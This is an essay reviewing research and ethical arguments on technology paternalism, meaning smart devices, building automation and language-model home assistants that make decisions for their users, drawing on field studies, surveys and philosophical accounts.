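In 2024 the organisers of the German BigBrotherAwards, negative prizes for offences against privacy, gave one to the trend of technology paternalism. Rena Tangens's award speech, *Technology Paternalism*, opens with a kettle that beeps when she lifts it and an express train whose closing doors set off an alarm of over 70 decibels.

Several of her examples are annoying without being paternalistic in the strict sense. She herself reports that the railway based the alarm on a regulation meant to help visually impaired passengers, so most of the people it annoys are not the ones it is meant to help. (A representative of a Swiss organisation for blind people also finds such signals too loud.) She also includes the video assistant in football, but it measures offside to the centimetre to make the result fair, not for the striker's own good.

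Tangens calls a quieter type "the really dangerous one". This technology is so convenient and works so smoothly that people don't notice it making choices for them. She quotes former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who thought it was a bug that a search gave more than one answer. She also describes a prototype phone without apps that Deutsche Telekom presented in February 2024. The owner would ask for a flight, a hotel and a good restaurant, and an AI program would choose which options to show. Tangens asks whether a restaurant might be shown because it had paid for reviews or paid the AI provider directly.

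This is a hard case for a definition based on perception. The owner asked for a restaurant and got one, so she feels no limit, and on Rochi and colleagues' definition there is no technology paternalism. But a patient whose doctor hides her diagnosis doesn't feel a limit either, and that is a textbook example of paternalism. Perception may be the right thing to measure in a study of why people reject a product, but it can't be the test of whether paternalism has taken place, because successfully concealed paternalism would then not count.

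One repair would be to ask whether the user would object if she knew what the system had left out. This test would cover both the patient and the owner of the phone, but it would be hard to apply, because people may say in a survey that they want to see every restaurant and then never open the list.

It is less certain that the unnoticed type is also the most dangerous. Tangens argues that people lose skills they don't practise. Somebody who always follows a navigation system never builds a rough map in her head, and is then stuck in a strange city when the battery dies. This is plausible, but she supports it with examples, not measurements. A better reason for concern may be that people don't complain about restrictions they haven't noticed, so the designer doesn't learn about mistakes. However, a faulty lock that everyone can see may keep a nurse from her patients, which is worse than missing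 a better dinner because a phone hid the restaurant. If restaurants do pay for their places, the phone is a tool of commercial control that its sellers present as a service.

### Is it avoidable?

Designers can reply that they have no neutral option. The phone has to put some restaurant first, and a thermostat has to ship with some temperature set. Sunstein makes the general point in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that "some form of choice architecture is inevitable", meaning that somebody always has to arrange the options and the arrangement will influence what people choose. It seems to follow that all technology is paternalistic, and that critics can only ask designers to steer people well.

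Steering a user's choice isn't always paternalistic, because it isn't always meant for the user's good. A factory may ship its thermostats at 20 degrees because this is the middle of the dial. More importantly, favouring one choice is different from ruling out others. A thermostat that starts at 19 degrees but can be turned up to 25 favours 19, while one that won't go above 19 rules out anything warmer. Every thermostat has to start at some temperature, which is a reason to accept a default but not a cap.

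*Systemic Digital Exploitation and Counteractive Persuasive Technologies* (2026) relies on a similar distinction. It proposes tools that help people resist exploitative apps, for instance by adding friction, and admits that friction also steers people. It replies that the user still makes the final decision, and that a system forcing a predetermined "good" outcome would by definition not be one of these tools. It adds that exploitative design has already biased the user's choices, so there was no neutral situation for the tools to disturb. This is a fair answer to the demand for neutrality, but the definition doesn't specify how much friction is too much. For example, a ten-second pause before an app opens leaves the decision with the user, but an hour-long pause comes close to making it for her.

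The same distinction helps with the film service. If it has 4,000 titles and the screen has room for 20, the first screen will leave out 99.5% of them, whoever designs it. But the service can choose whether to provide a search box and whether to reveal that there are more films. Similarly, the phone without apps favours one restaurant if the owner can ask for the others and get an honest list, and closes off the others if she can't.

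### Why it would be wrong

Taking away someone's choice may still leave them better off. The home user whose drill won't start keeps his eyesight, so we need to explain what he could reasonably complain about. In *Why paternalism is wrong (when it is wrong)*, Parry (2026) bases the complaint on a right of control. Each of us may control how others use our body and property, and Parry argues that competent people have a similar right over how others use their good. According to a summary by LSE (2026), his university, people who seek to benefit us "without adequately consulting our will" trespass on something that is ours to control.

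In the abstract of a 2024 talk with the same title, Parry concluded that once somebody has rejected a beneficial intervention, others may not use its benefits to justify it. If the owner of the drill has understood the risk and refused the protection, the manufacturer can no longer justify the lock on the grounds that it protects his eyes. It would need another reason, such as preventing harm to someone else. This comes close to Spiekermann and Pallas's rule about costs to others, and it explains why the lock could wrong him even if it saves his sight.

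The abstract of the talk refers to benefiting people "against our will", whereas the 2026 summary refers to not consulting their will adequately. This small difference matters for devices that people don't notice. The owner of the phone hasn't rejected anything, so she might have no complaint under the earlier wording, but she might have one under the later wording because nobody asked her. A manufacturer with a million customers could ask each of them during set-up, which may be adequate for restaurants but seems insufficient for a device that can lock a door.

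*Paternalism and Exclusion* (Van Oosterum, 2024) argues against explanations of this kind, on which something about a person's situation morally rules out acting for her well-being. A note in the preprint lists earlier papers by Parry among those that place the wrong of paternalism in treating a person's well-being as a reason. Resistance to such explanations is understandable, because an engineer's concern for a stranger's eyes is normally to her credit, and it seems odd that the stranger's refusal should make it wrong for her to act on it. Parry's comparison with property makes this less odd, since wanting to improve a neighbour's garden is also kind but doesn't entitle anyone to dig it up.

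Sunstein (2026), in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, starts from people's welfare. He distinguishes three responses to research on how people depart from perfect rationality. Coercive paternalists think the findings strengthen the case for mandates and bans. Libertarian paternalists, with whom he sympathises, prefer warnings, reminders and default settings. Antipaternalists would at most help people become better at choosing. Sunstein thinks each can be right, depending on the conditions. When nearly everyone makes the same mistake, the case for coercion is stronger. When people differ, the libertarian paternalist's tools are often better, and when people are also well informed and free from bias, it makes sense to leave them alone.

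Applied to devices, Sunstein's approach would give different answers for different functions of the same house or car. Nearly everybody is safer with a seat belt, so a car that requires one may be defensible, and Sunstein accepts compulsory seat-belt laws. People differ a good deal in how warm they like their bedrooms, which favours a default temperature that they can change. For Sunstein, good enough evidence that most users are making a mistake could justify locking a setting, but for Parry that evidence alone couldn't justify it if the user is competent and has refused.

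Sunstein and Parry may disagree less about people who want a machine to choose. In his essay on the three camps, Sunstein says that deciding not to choose is itself a choice, and that respecting it isn't paternalistic. On this view, a household that gladly leaves the boiler to the software has no complaint, and it has also consulted its own will, as Parry requires. Their agreement covers only what the household knew it was handing over, and it is hard to see how it could still hold once somebody wants the task back and can't have it.

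Sunstein uses satellite navigation as a model of steering that respects freedom, because the driver can ignore the route at any junction. Tangens uses it as an example of a skill people lose. Both can be right, because a driver who has followed the directions for ten years is still free to take a different turn but may no longer know where it leads.

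## How do automated surroundings take decisions away from people?

Automated surroundings can take decisions away from people by blocking an action, as when a drill won't start. Critics of technology paternalism tend to discuss these cases, but people also lose decisions in less obvious ways. A machine may act before anyone notices, correcting it may be more trouble than it is worth, or overriding it may switch off something else the user wants. Over the years, people also lose skills they don't practise and change their habits to suit the system. A driver may come to depend on her navigation system, for example, even though she is free to take another route.

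Much of the field evidence comes from offices, where researchers can record every change to the lights and blinds for months without monitoring people at home.

### The missing switch

The simplest way to take a decision away from people is to give them no switch for it. *Behavioral Aspects of Lighting and Occupancy Sensors in Private Offices*, by Pigg, Eilers and Reed, covers 63 private offices in a new business school building at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, where researchers recorded presence and lighting every minute for eleven months of 1995. Each ceiling lamp had three tubes. In most of the offices, two wall switches let the occupant light the middle tube, the outer two or all three. In ten offices, the occupant could switch only the outer tubes, and a light sensor turned on the middle one whenever the room was dim and occupied. An occupant with a migraine who closed the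 blinds and switched off the outer tubes would have made the room dim, which would have caused the middle tubes to come on.

Few people would have missed the second switch. In the offices that had both switches, occupants used full lighting about nine tenths of the time, and only four offices departed from it more than 15% of the time. But one of those four occupants clearly preferred a single tube per lamp, and without the second switch she would have disliked the light for much of her working day. Average satisfaction figures can easily hide a case like hers.

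In *Automatic vs Manual Control Strategy for Window Blinds and Ceiling Lights*, Lolli, Nocente and colleagues (2019) tested a system that removed more of the options. Eleven people did their normal computer work in two identical test offices in Trondheim, Norway, over 19 days. In one office, a computer controlled the ceiling lights and the outside shading, and the occupant could adjust only a desk lamp. In the other, wall switches controlled both. People rated the light as satisfactory 67% of the time in the automatic office and 81% in the manual one. They found it too bright 22% of the time in the automatic office and 3% in the manual one.

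A decision by the researchers explains part of this difference. They first set the shading to close at 2,000 lux (a measure of the light falling on the desk), but it let through only about 5% of the light, and the room became so dark that the ceiling lights came on. They raised the limit to 3,000 lux to save electricity, knowing that this might increase glare. Occupants of the automatic office had to accept that compromise, while those in the manual office could make their own. However, people in the manual office more often found the light too dim (15% of the time against 9%). With eleven participants, one or two people's preferences could have shifted the totals, and a better-chosen limit might have narrowed the gap between the offices.

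### Acting before anyone notices

In the 1990s Michael Mozer, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, let software run the heating, hot water, ventilation and lights in his home, a former schoolhouse near Boulder. More than 75 sensors recorded temperature, light, sound and movement. The software used neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, rather than a timetable written by Mozer. They predicted where he would go next, so that the software could light a room just before he entered. The heating had to start even earlier, while he was still out and couldn't see what the software had decided.

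The software tried to minimise a combined measure of energy use and discomfort. It counted discomfort only when Mozer corrected a setting himself, for example by turning up a lamp. Since a dimmer lamp uses less electricity, a lower setting scored better for as long as he didn't object.

Tracking which settings people change is a clever way for software to learn what they want without constantly asking them. It works if people change the settings they dislike. If someone doesn't notice a setting, or notices but can't be bothered to change it, the software records their discomfort as satisfaction.

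A machine can also make its own state hard to see. *Lightswitch-2002* (Reinhart, 2004) uses field data to simulate how office workers use lamps and blinds. One type of simulated worker opens her blinds every morning for maximum daylight. Her electric lamps dim automatically when the daylight is strong, and when she leaves, the room is so bright that she doesn't notice they are still on. Because they stay on after working hours, she can end up using more electric light than a colleague who always keeps the blinds down. Automatic dimming saved between 0% and 60% of the lighting energy, depending on how reliably people switched off dimmed lamps. The simulation is simplified (its blinds are always fully open or fully closed), but the problem is general, because a lamp that adapts more smoothly to daylight is harder to notice when it is on.

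People who adjust a learning thermostat may not notice what the software infers from the adjustment. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), Rayoung Yang and Mark Newman interviewed 23 people about the Nest, which builds a heating schedule from its owner's adjustments. Ten of them also kept a diary for three weeks. People liked the Nest overall but found its learning less useful and less intuitive than they had expected, largely because it couldn't tell why somebody had done something. A parent who turns up the heat at three in the morning for a sick baby makes the same adjustment as someone who wants a warm house at that hour every night. Some participants worked around such mistakes, while others lived with a schedule they hadn't really chosen, though they could have changed it at any time.

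### More trouble than it is worth

People overrule machines when the action is obvious and easy to reverse. In *Monitoring manual control of electric lighting and blinds*, Reinhart and Voss (2003) followed ten German offices from March to December 2000. Occupants could override the automatic outside blinds, and they accepted automatic opening more readily than closing. Lolli and colleagues, citing this work, report that when the system lowered the blinds against the sun, the occupants raised them again 88% of the time.

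The 88% reversal rate comes from only ten offices, and it should not be generalized to everything a building automates. Lowered blinds are hard to miss because they block the view and darken the room. All of the occupants used the blinds themselves to keep out strong direct sun, so they seem to have objected to when the system lowered them, or how far, rather than to lowered blinds as such.

Reinhart notes that people are less likely to interrupt their work to use a switch near the door than a control within easy reach. He also cites studies in which occupants of single offices left their blinds untouched for weeks or months. Someone who dislikes a setting may therefore leave it alone if the switch is by the door, but change it if the switch is on her desk.

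A made-up example shows how much can depend on the effort of correcting an automatic choice. Suppose a house makes 200 automatic choices a day about light, heat, blinds, music and so on, and six of them (3%) are unwanted. The resident would spend at most 5 seconds to be rid of the mildest annoyance, 10, 20 and 40 seconds and 2 minutes for the next four, and 10 minutes for the worst. She corrects a choice only if doing so takes less time than she would spend on it.

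| Effort per correction | Choices she corrects each day | Unwanted choices that stand each day | Unwanted choices that stand each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds (a switch within reach) | 5 | 1 | 365 |
| 30 seconds (a phone app) | 3 | 3 | 1,095 |
| 4 minutes (a setting deep in a menu) | 1 | 5 | 1,825 |

Nothing is forbidden in any of these cases, and residents can override every choice the house makes. With the phone app, three of the six unwanted choices still stand. If the software learns from corrections, as Mozer's did, it will count only three mistakes in 200 choices and calculate that it is right 98.5% of the time, when the true figure is 97%. It also gets no signal to change the three uncorrected choices, so they may recur for years.

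The three choices that stand arguably matter little to a resident who notices everything and uses the app quickly, since they are the ones she minds least and are together worth only 35 seconds of her day. But someone with a tremor might need three minutes for each correction, and she would then correct only the worst of the six, although her house has the same override as everyone else's. The example also assumes that people notice all six. If the resident never finds out about the 10-minute problem, even a switch on her armrest won't help her correct it.

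### An override that costs something else

An override may also be easy to use but too broad. Meerbeek, te Kulve and colleagues (2014), in *Building automation and perceived control*, studied automatic outside blinds in 40 Dutch offices for five months. Occupants could override a single movement or switch off the automatic mode. The researchers recorded 3,433 adjustments, a little less than one per office per day, and users initiated 73.6% of them. The automatic mode was off in most of the offices.

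Many people gave up the automatic mode entirely, which is a better sign of rejection than the 73.6%. Once somebody has switched the mode off, a person has to make every later adjustment, including those the machine would have made in the same way, so the 73.6% is not a rate of rejection.

Switching off automatic blinds stops the movements a person dislikes, but also those she would have welcomed. An occupant tired of the blinds closing in front of her may still be glad when they open after the sun has gone, as the German office workers often were. If one switch controls both movements, she has to give up both. The building's owner also loses something. Meerbeek, van Druenen and colleagues, in *Impact of blinds usage on energy consumption*, used the Dutch records to simulate heating and cooling, and found that the way people used the blinds significantly affected energy use.

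The automatic mode may have failed to please so often because the weather only weakly predicted when people adjusted the blinds. The strongest correlation that Meerbeek and colleagues report, between hours of sunshine and people lowering the blinds themselves, was 0.354, which in a simple linear model would account for about an eighth of the variation. Glare on a screen, a wish for privacy or a liking for the view might explain some of the rest, and a rooftop sensor can't measure any of these.

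Not every automatic blind meets this resistance. In *Office Worker Response to an Automated Venetian Blind and Electric Lighting System* (1998), a pilot study of a prototype that coordinated blinds and lamps, most of the 14 office workers were satisfied and there were few complaints. The pilot is too small to outweigh the Dutch field study, but it is a reason not to assume that the Dutch result applies to all automation.

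### Skills that fade

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described another way of losing control in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the people who supervise industrial plants. Engineers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches and steps in when something goes wrong. But manual skills deteriorate without practice, and so does the knowledge needed to work out what is happening. The operator takes over in unusual situations, which require more skill than routine work, after having had less practice than before. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may require the most investment in training because operators seldom need to intervene. She also pointed out that the first supervisors of automated plants had learned the job by hand, while their successors would not have.

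The NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and his colleagues tested part of this argument on sixteen airline pilots in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. They could still scan the instruments and handle the aircraft reasonably well, but had much more trouble tracking their position without a map display, deciding what came next on the route, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

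If the same pattern holds for household tasks, people will remember how to turn a radiator valve but forget which setting keeps the pipes from freezing. Residents could still override the system, but they would no longer know when to do so. Airline pilots also get regular training, which nobody gets for a heating system.

Losing a skill doesn't always matter. Few people regret that they can't keep a coal fire burning overnight, and a resident whose heating software fails can usually call a technician. The loss matters more when the task is urgent and help is far away, or when the automation tends to fail just when people most need the skill, such as during a power cut in winter.

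### People adapt to the system

In the Milwaukee offices, people changed their habits within months. All the rooms had sensors that detected whether anyone was present, but in 21 rooms the sensors were not connected to the lights. In another 18, which had the same wall switches, the sensor turned off the lights about ten minutes after the room emptied. This let Pigg and colleagues compare people who had to switch off the lights themselves with people who didn't.

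Office occupants with working sensors were only about half as likely to turn off the lights when they left as those without. In the offices without working sensors, all but one of the occupants switched off the lights at least 90% of the time when leaving for four hours or more, and lights stayed on overnight only three times in eleven months. One woman in this group thought her sensor was working and asked why her lights didn't go off. When somebody explained, she began turning them off by hand.

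The change in habits reduced the savings. If people had behaved as before, the sensors would have saved about 234 hours of lighting per office per year. They saved 164 hours, because lamps that people would once have switched off as they left stayed on until the sensor's delay ran out. The shortfall was 30%, and the sensors didn't pay for themselves.

Still, people didn't all adapt in the same way. In seven of the 18 offices with working sensors, the occupants kept switching off the lights more than 90% of the time before a long absence. In four, they did so less than 5% of the time. In a survey, 17 people said the new technology had changed how they used their lights and explained how. Twelve of them said in effect that they no longer bothered to turn the lights on and off.

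The people in those four offices could still have pressed the switch on the way out, so calling this a loss of freedom would be an exaggeration. But they had come to depend on the sensor, and if somebody had disconnected it without telling them, their lights might have stayed on all night.

### When a language model guesses the wish

The blinds and thermostats described so far followed fixed rules or schedules learned from behaviour. In February 2025, Amazon introduced a different kind of home assistant, Alexa+, and later that year Google began replacing the older assistant on its home speakers with Gemini for Home. Both use large language models, the type of AI used in chatbots. A resident can say that the living room is too gloomy for reading, without naming a lamp or a brightness, and the model works out what to do.

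This could solve much of the problem that Yang and Newman found with the Nest. The parent of the sick baby can tell the assistant "warmer, just for tonight", which makes clear that she doesn't want a new schedule. Speaking also takes less effort than opening an app. If saying "put it back" took two seconds and always worked, the resident in the example above would correct all six unwanted choices.

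When an assistant controls a room, the user may find it harder to know what to undo. If she asks for a cosy evening, the assistant might dim four lamps, lower the blinds and raise the heating by a degree. She sees the lamps at once and asks for a little more light, but the heating stays a degree higher. People also learn what to expect from a switch because it does the same thing every time, whereas the assistant may respond differently to the same words the next evening because the time or the earlier conversation has changed.

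Assistants also have trouble with impossible requests. Someone can ask an assistant to dim a lamp that doesn't exist, which they couldn't do with a switch, and the assistant should explain that there is no such lamp. *HomeBench* (2025), by Silin Li, Yuhang Guo and colleagues, tested 13 language models on household commands, including some that no device in the home could carry out. When such a command concerned several devices, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, never gave a fully correct response. That model is now several generations old, so the result is a poor guide to how often current assistants fail. It does show that a model can understand a sentence fluently without knowing what a particular home can do.

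How much control a resident loses depends largely on whether the model writes down a rule once or makes a new decision each time. Alexa+ and Gemini for Home let people create automations by describing them, such as turning on the hall light at sunset. The resident can look up, change or delete the resulting routine, so the model has only saved her the work of setting it up. If she instead lets the assistant judge every evening when the hall seems dark, she has no rule to check and can only watch what happens and object.

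### When handing over a task increases control

In *Freedom and Privacy in Ambient Intelligence* (2005), the philosopher Philip Brey argued that responsive surroundings can give people more control by responding better to their deliberate actions, supplying information they would otherwise lack, and getting things done with less effort. He also recognized that they could reduce control, for example when a device makes a wrong inference about its user or serves somebody else's interests.

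The house with 200 automatic choices supports his optimism more than a count of its three unwanted choices would suggest. If the resident made all 200 choices herself, at five seconds each, she would spend nearly 17 minutes a day on them. With the phone app, she spends a minute and a half correcting the three she doesn't want, and she considers the annoyance as bad as losing another 35 seconds. By her own reckoning, she gains almost 15 minutes a day for decisions she cares about.

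The gain depends on her noticing the serious mistakes. If the house also leaves the back door unlocked every night without her knowing, and she would gladly spend half an hour a day to prevent that, she is worse off than if she did everything by hand. Delegation therefore works best for tasks whose failures are visible or small. Room lighting usually meets this condition, but a door lock doesn't unless something reports whether it is locked.

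Delegating a task can itself be an exercise of autonomy. Someone who gives her tax return to an accountant hasn't lost control of her finances, because she chose to do it, can read the result and can take the work back next year. But some people rely on machines they didn't choose, as the Milwaukee staff and teachers did with their sensors. The researchers told them that their lights might work differently and gave them a short description, but made no special effort to explain the controls. Still, those with working sensors and both wall switches could decide every evening whether to press the switch at the door or leave it to the machine, and they made different decisions. Their colleagues with no switch for the middle tube never had that choice, so they couldn't delegate it to the sensor.

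To take a task back, the resident needs a way to turn off the automation and must still know how to do the task herself. If she has sold the old dial thermostat and forgotten how the timer works, her original consent gives her little control now. Someone who did not consent may also have to live with the result. If one partner sets up the house and has the app on his phone, he can correct the heating in thirty seconds, while the other partner may have to ask him to do it.

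## Do people mind when devices decide for them?

People will often accept a device that decides for them if it is useful enough, even when they feel less in control. *Is Context-Aware Computing Taking Control Away from the User?* (Louise Barkhuus and Anind Dey, 2003) compared three ways a mobile phone could adapt to its owner's circumstances. Suppose the owner wants her phone to be silent during lectures. With personalisation, she sets this up herself. With passive context-awareness, the phone detects that she is in a lecture and notifies her, but she has to silence it. With active context-awareness, the phone detects the lecture and silences itself.

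Barkhuus and Dey divided 23 people among the three levels and for five days had them imagine using such services in their daily lives. The participants felt less in control with either kind of context-awareness than with personalisation, but still preferred both kinds. Barkhuus and Dey concluded that people will give up some control if a service is useful enough.

The result for the passive phone is surprising because that phone leaves the decision to its owner. Perhaps people begin to feel a loss of control when a device monitors them and raises the subject, before it has decided anything. But each level had only about eight people, and they were judging imagined phones.

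### Wanting a fridge that shops

Spiekermann asked about 4,000 people in Germany similar questions. In January 2007, 266 of them, mostly under 30 and recruited through handouts on her university's campus, read illustrated descriptions of three products set in 2015. A fridge ordered food by itself, a car braked when it exceeded the speed limit, and another car booked a garage appointment when a part was about to wear out. Each product acted first and informed its owner afterwards, which is level 7 on Sheridan's scale as listed by the FAA.

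She then used a statistical model to estimate which opinions about a product went with wanting to use it. The model separated judgements from feelings, since someone can consider a self-ordering fridge beneficial and still find the idea annoying. Feelings were related to the intention to use all three products, but judgements were reliably related to it only for the garage service. Perceived control influenced those feelings more than anything else in the model.

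The model accounted for 58% to 68% of the variation in people's intentions, compared with 51% to 56% in the same data for an older standard model based on usefulness and ease of use. Usefulness remained important in the new model, which is consistent with Barkhuus and Dey's work.

For the fridge, Spiekermann also asked whether people would buy it. Perceived control had a strong direct link to buying but a much weaker one to using. She concluded that people can well imagine using a service that deprives them of control but are less willing to pay for it. One possible reason is that a buyer has to live with the fridge's decisions, while someone trying a friend's fridge can walk away.

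Privacy concerns hardly mattered, except for a small effect in the garage scenario. Spiekermann suggests that researchers may overestimate privacy as an obstacle to selling such products. That conclusion may depend on her product descriptions, which emphasised what the products did for their owners. When she asked people about RFID tags in their shopping, most preferred to disable the tags permanently.

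Fear that a product would malfunction had no significant influence either. People were more concerned about losing time or money, or about whether the product would fit into their daily lives. This suggests that better engineering won't persuade everyone. Someone who enjoys going to the market loses that pleasure when the fridge does the shopping, even if the fridge makes no mistakes.

The test of the speed system is the weakest of the three, because participants read that the law would require it in almost every car. It is hard to say what an "intention to use" means when people have no choice. A more general problem is that the model rests on correlations. People who like a product may say they feel in control of it because they like it.

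### Changing one sentence

Spiekermann's November 2005 experiment deals better with the second problem because each participant's level of control was assigned at random. The German newspaper *Die Zeit* advertised the study, and 3,675 people, mostly well-educated men, assessed all four products online: the fridge, the two car services and a desk with a camera.

Everyone read the same descriptions except for one sentence at the end. In the low-control version, the desk switched on its camera during a phone call and adjusted it to the person's seating position. In the high-control version, it offered to do so. Similarly, the speeding car either slowed down by itself or recommended that the driver brake.

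The table gives the average ratings of the two groups. The effect size r is 0 when the version makes no difference. By convention, an effect is small from 0.1, medium from 0.3 and large from 0.5.

| Product | Felt control: machine decides | Felt control: person decides | r | Intention to use: machine decides | Intention to use: person decides | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge | 2.88 | 3.09 | 0.08 | 3.27 | 3.39 | 0.05 |
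| Desk | 2.76 | 2.88 | 0.05 | 3.28 | 3.34 | 0.03 |
| Speed system | 2.25 | 2.92 | 0.27 | 3.12 | 3.28 | 0.06 |
| Garage service | 2.61 | 3.06 | 0.18 | 3.37 | 3.54 | 0.09 |

People noticed the difference in control most clearly with the speed system, probably because its high-control version left the braking to the driver. The desk would do the same job in both versions, but in one it would ask first. Even with the speed system, though, more control barely increased people's wish to use it.

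To see how small the effect is, suppose we pick one person at random from each group and the ratings follow a bell curve. The person who read that the driver does the braking would report more control in about 66 of 100 such pairs, but a stronger intention to use the system in only about 54, compared with the 50 we would expect if the version made no difference. Most of the differences in the table are statistically significant, but with 3,675 participants even a trivial difference can be significant.

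The experiment supports Spiekermann's claim that control makes products more acceptable, but suggests that the effect is much weaker than her model implies. As she notes, the link in the model may come partly from people's temperament. Optimists may feel in control of most things and also like most things. One sentence at the end of a description may also be too little to make people feel what they would lose. A driver might object more strongly after her car had slowed down on its own for the third time in one journey.

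A marketing agency also gave the questionnaire on paper to 200 people chosen to roughly match the German population. For the speed system, the effect on how much control people felt they had was larger than in the online version (r = 0.34), but the difference in intention to use it could easily have been due to chance. Only the garage service produced a statistically significant difference in intention to use, with averages of 3.61 and 3.92 (r = 0.17).

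These more typical Germans felt more in control of every product than the online participants did, whichever version they read. In the online sample, people over 50 generally felt more in control than people under 30. This suggests that unease about automation doesn't come mainly from people who don't understand computers. Familiarity with computers may make it easier to imagine what an automatic system could do without the user's permission.

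All these figures describe what people said they would do. In the research Spiekermann cites, intentions and later behaviour correlate at about 0.53 on average, so intentions account for a little over a quarter of the variation in behaviour. People also get used to automation. Spiekermann mentions pilots who came to prefer it with experience, and motorists who once argued about whether cars should have automatic starters.

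### Being able to step in

Schweitzer and Van den Hende (2016), in *To Be or Not to Be in Thrall to the March of Smart Products*, studied what they call perceived disempowerment, the feeling that a product takes away one's freedom to choose or act. They first gave 134 people from local households five minutes to write down the advantages and disadvantages of a health monitor that didn't yet exist. The monitor would take blood samples, record meals and exercise, suggest groceries and recipes, and send the data to a doctor.

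Participants listed 280 advantages and 197 disadvantages. Of the disadvantages, 73 (37%) concerned disempowerment, one of the most common categories. The task didn't mention control, so this is better evidence that people care about it than a high score on a question about control would be. But the figures count statements, so we can't tell from them what share of the participants was worried.

The monitor mostly gives advice, and its users could eat whatever they liked. Even so, 56 of the 73 statements were about depending on technology and losing the ability to judge for oneself what a healthy life is. One participant feared "stultification because you no longer think for yourself". This is closer to Bainbridge's worry about fading skills than to Spiekermann and Pallas's worry about machines that nobody can overrule. A stop button would do little to help, since these users can already ignore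 the advice.

Schweitzer and Van den Hende then ran an experiment in which they varied how autonomously music apps worked. The more autonomous apps made people feel more disempowered, and people who felt disempowered were less inclined to adopt them. In a second experiment, set in a smart home, they added a design that let users intervene in what the product did, and this reduced the feeling of disempowerment.

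The chance to intervene made people who are usually slow to take up new technology more willing to adopt the product, but it had no such effect on people who like to try new things first. Schweitzer and Van den Hende had expected something like this, because enthusiasts tend to trust technology and worry less that it will fail.

This could mislead manufacturers. A company's first customers are usually enthusiasts, so if it runs a trial with them, it may conclude that an override isn't worth the cost. The people who would value an override buy later, or don't buy because the device lacks one.

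One suitable design, according to Schweitzer and Van den Hende, is an interface that shows what a system is about to learn, explains the expected result and asks for permission. A learning thermostat with this interface could ask whether to heat the house at three every morning, and the parent of the sick baby could say no. Schweitzer and Van den Hende concede that asking may make a product less efficient. Asking also adds to the stream of questions that Spiekermann and Pallas expected to disturb people's calm.

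### Tasks people want to keep

How much people mind also depends on what the device takes over. *Smart Product Breakthroughs Depend on Customer Control*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes experiments in which people were especially reluctant to delegate tasks they identify with. Its examples include driving enthusiasts who would have to stop driving, and people who find meaning in cooking, mowing the lawn or even vacuuming.

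*Perceived loss of autonomy and personal control* (2026) distinguishes two complaints that earlier research often treated as one. Loss of autonomy was more prominent when technology took over personally meaningful tasks, such as shopping, while loss of personal control had more influence for practical tasks, such as driving. For instance, a shopper might miss choosing the tomatoes, while a passenger in a driverless car might only want to know that she could stop it.

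The two accounts treat driving differently but needn't contradict each other, because driving is part of some people's identity and a way to get to work for others. Buying food also means more to some people than to others, so one household may hate the self-ordering fridge while another is grateful for it.

An average can hide differences between groups. In Spiekermann's online sample, women reacted slightly more strongly than men to losing control of the home products, while men reacted slightly more strongly to the speed system. She suggests that traditional roles may explain this, but the smaller paper sample didn't confirm the differences.

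### Measuring paternalism with a questionnaire

Rochi and colleagues designed their questionnaire to measure paternalism rather than loss of control in general. They interviewed 15 users of smart devices and picked out 163 statements. After removing duplicates and adding questions from earlier research, they had 89 candidate questions. They kept 28 after experts and consumers rated each one for clarity and relevance.

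Next, 280 members of a German online panel each answered the 28 questions about one product they knew, such as a smart watch, a thermostat or an autocorrect function. The researchers used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. They kept 16 questions, which fell into three groups. The answers of another 323 people fitted the same pattern.

Seven of the questions are about limits on freedom ("The system restricts my freedom") and five are about being unable to overrule the product ("I can't overrule the decisions of technology"). The last four are about the user's welfare ("The technology wants the best for me, even if that means overruling me").

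One of the welfare questions asks whether the technology may take control against the user's decisions in order to protect her. This is odd because someone who agrees seems to be giving permission, and on Dworkin's definition consent rules out paternalism. Of the 16 questions, this one was also the most weakly related to its group in both samples.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the first sample's averages were 3.11 for limits on freedom, 2.81 for being unable to overrule the product and 3.38 for welfare. All are below the midpoint of 4, so respondents on average leaned towards disagreeing that the product was paternalistic. This may partly reflect the products on the market, since people have less reason to resent a smart watch or a coffee machine than a drill that won't start.

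The researchers then compared the scores with other opinions of the same products. In the table below, 1 would mean that two scores rise together perfectly, −1 would mean that one falls as the other rises, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

| Opinion about the product | Limits on freedom | Unable to overrule | Welfare | Whole questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It acts autonomously | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
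| It is useful | −0.23 | −0.15 | 0.18 | −0.09 |
| It helps me get things done | −0.33 | −0.06 | 0.15 | −0.12 |
| It is easy to use | −0.38 | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.28 |

As Rochi and colleagues predicted, people found products more paternalistic when they saw them as more autonomous. People who felt limited by a product tended to find it less useful, but those who thought it was looking after them tended to find it slightly more useful. These opposite tendencies nearly cancel out in the total score, which is therefore a poor guide to whether somebody will reject a product. It makes more sense to report the three parts of the score separately.

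The results also suggest that people don't object to protection itself. A driver may appreciate a car that protects her and still resent being unable to switch off its alarm. This gives designers a reason to keep the protection and add an override.

Rochi and colleagues write that technology paternalism "significantly affects technology adoption", which goes further than their evidence. They measured opinions that usually go with wanting to use a product, not the intention to use it. Correlations also can't establish whether one opinion caused another. Confusing menus, for example, may make a thermostat's owner both find it hard to use and believe that she can't overrule it. In his doctoral thesis, *Essays on Technology Paternalism*, Rochi (2024) goes on to study intention and resistance directly, but he again relies on correlational studies.

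### Why people sometimes don't resist

Much of this research attributes people's objections to reactance, the urge to win back a freedom they feel they are losing. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the idea in 1966. A person feels reactance only if she believes she is free to do something and notices a threat to that freedom. She then tends to want the threatened option more, and may become hostile towards whoever is threatening it. A driver might leave her seat belt off for the last kilometre because the car's warning keeps sounding, although she would have readily fastened it without the warning.

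Ordinary annoyance is easy to mistake for reactance. Schweitzer and Van den Hende mention that many people switch off Microsoft Word's autocorrect function because it makes changes they don't want. Better software will satisfy these people if they only dislike the wrong corrections, but it won't help if they are reacting to a loss of freedom, because they may then resent the right corrections too.

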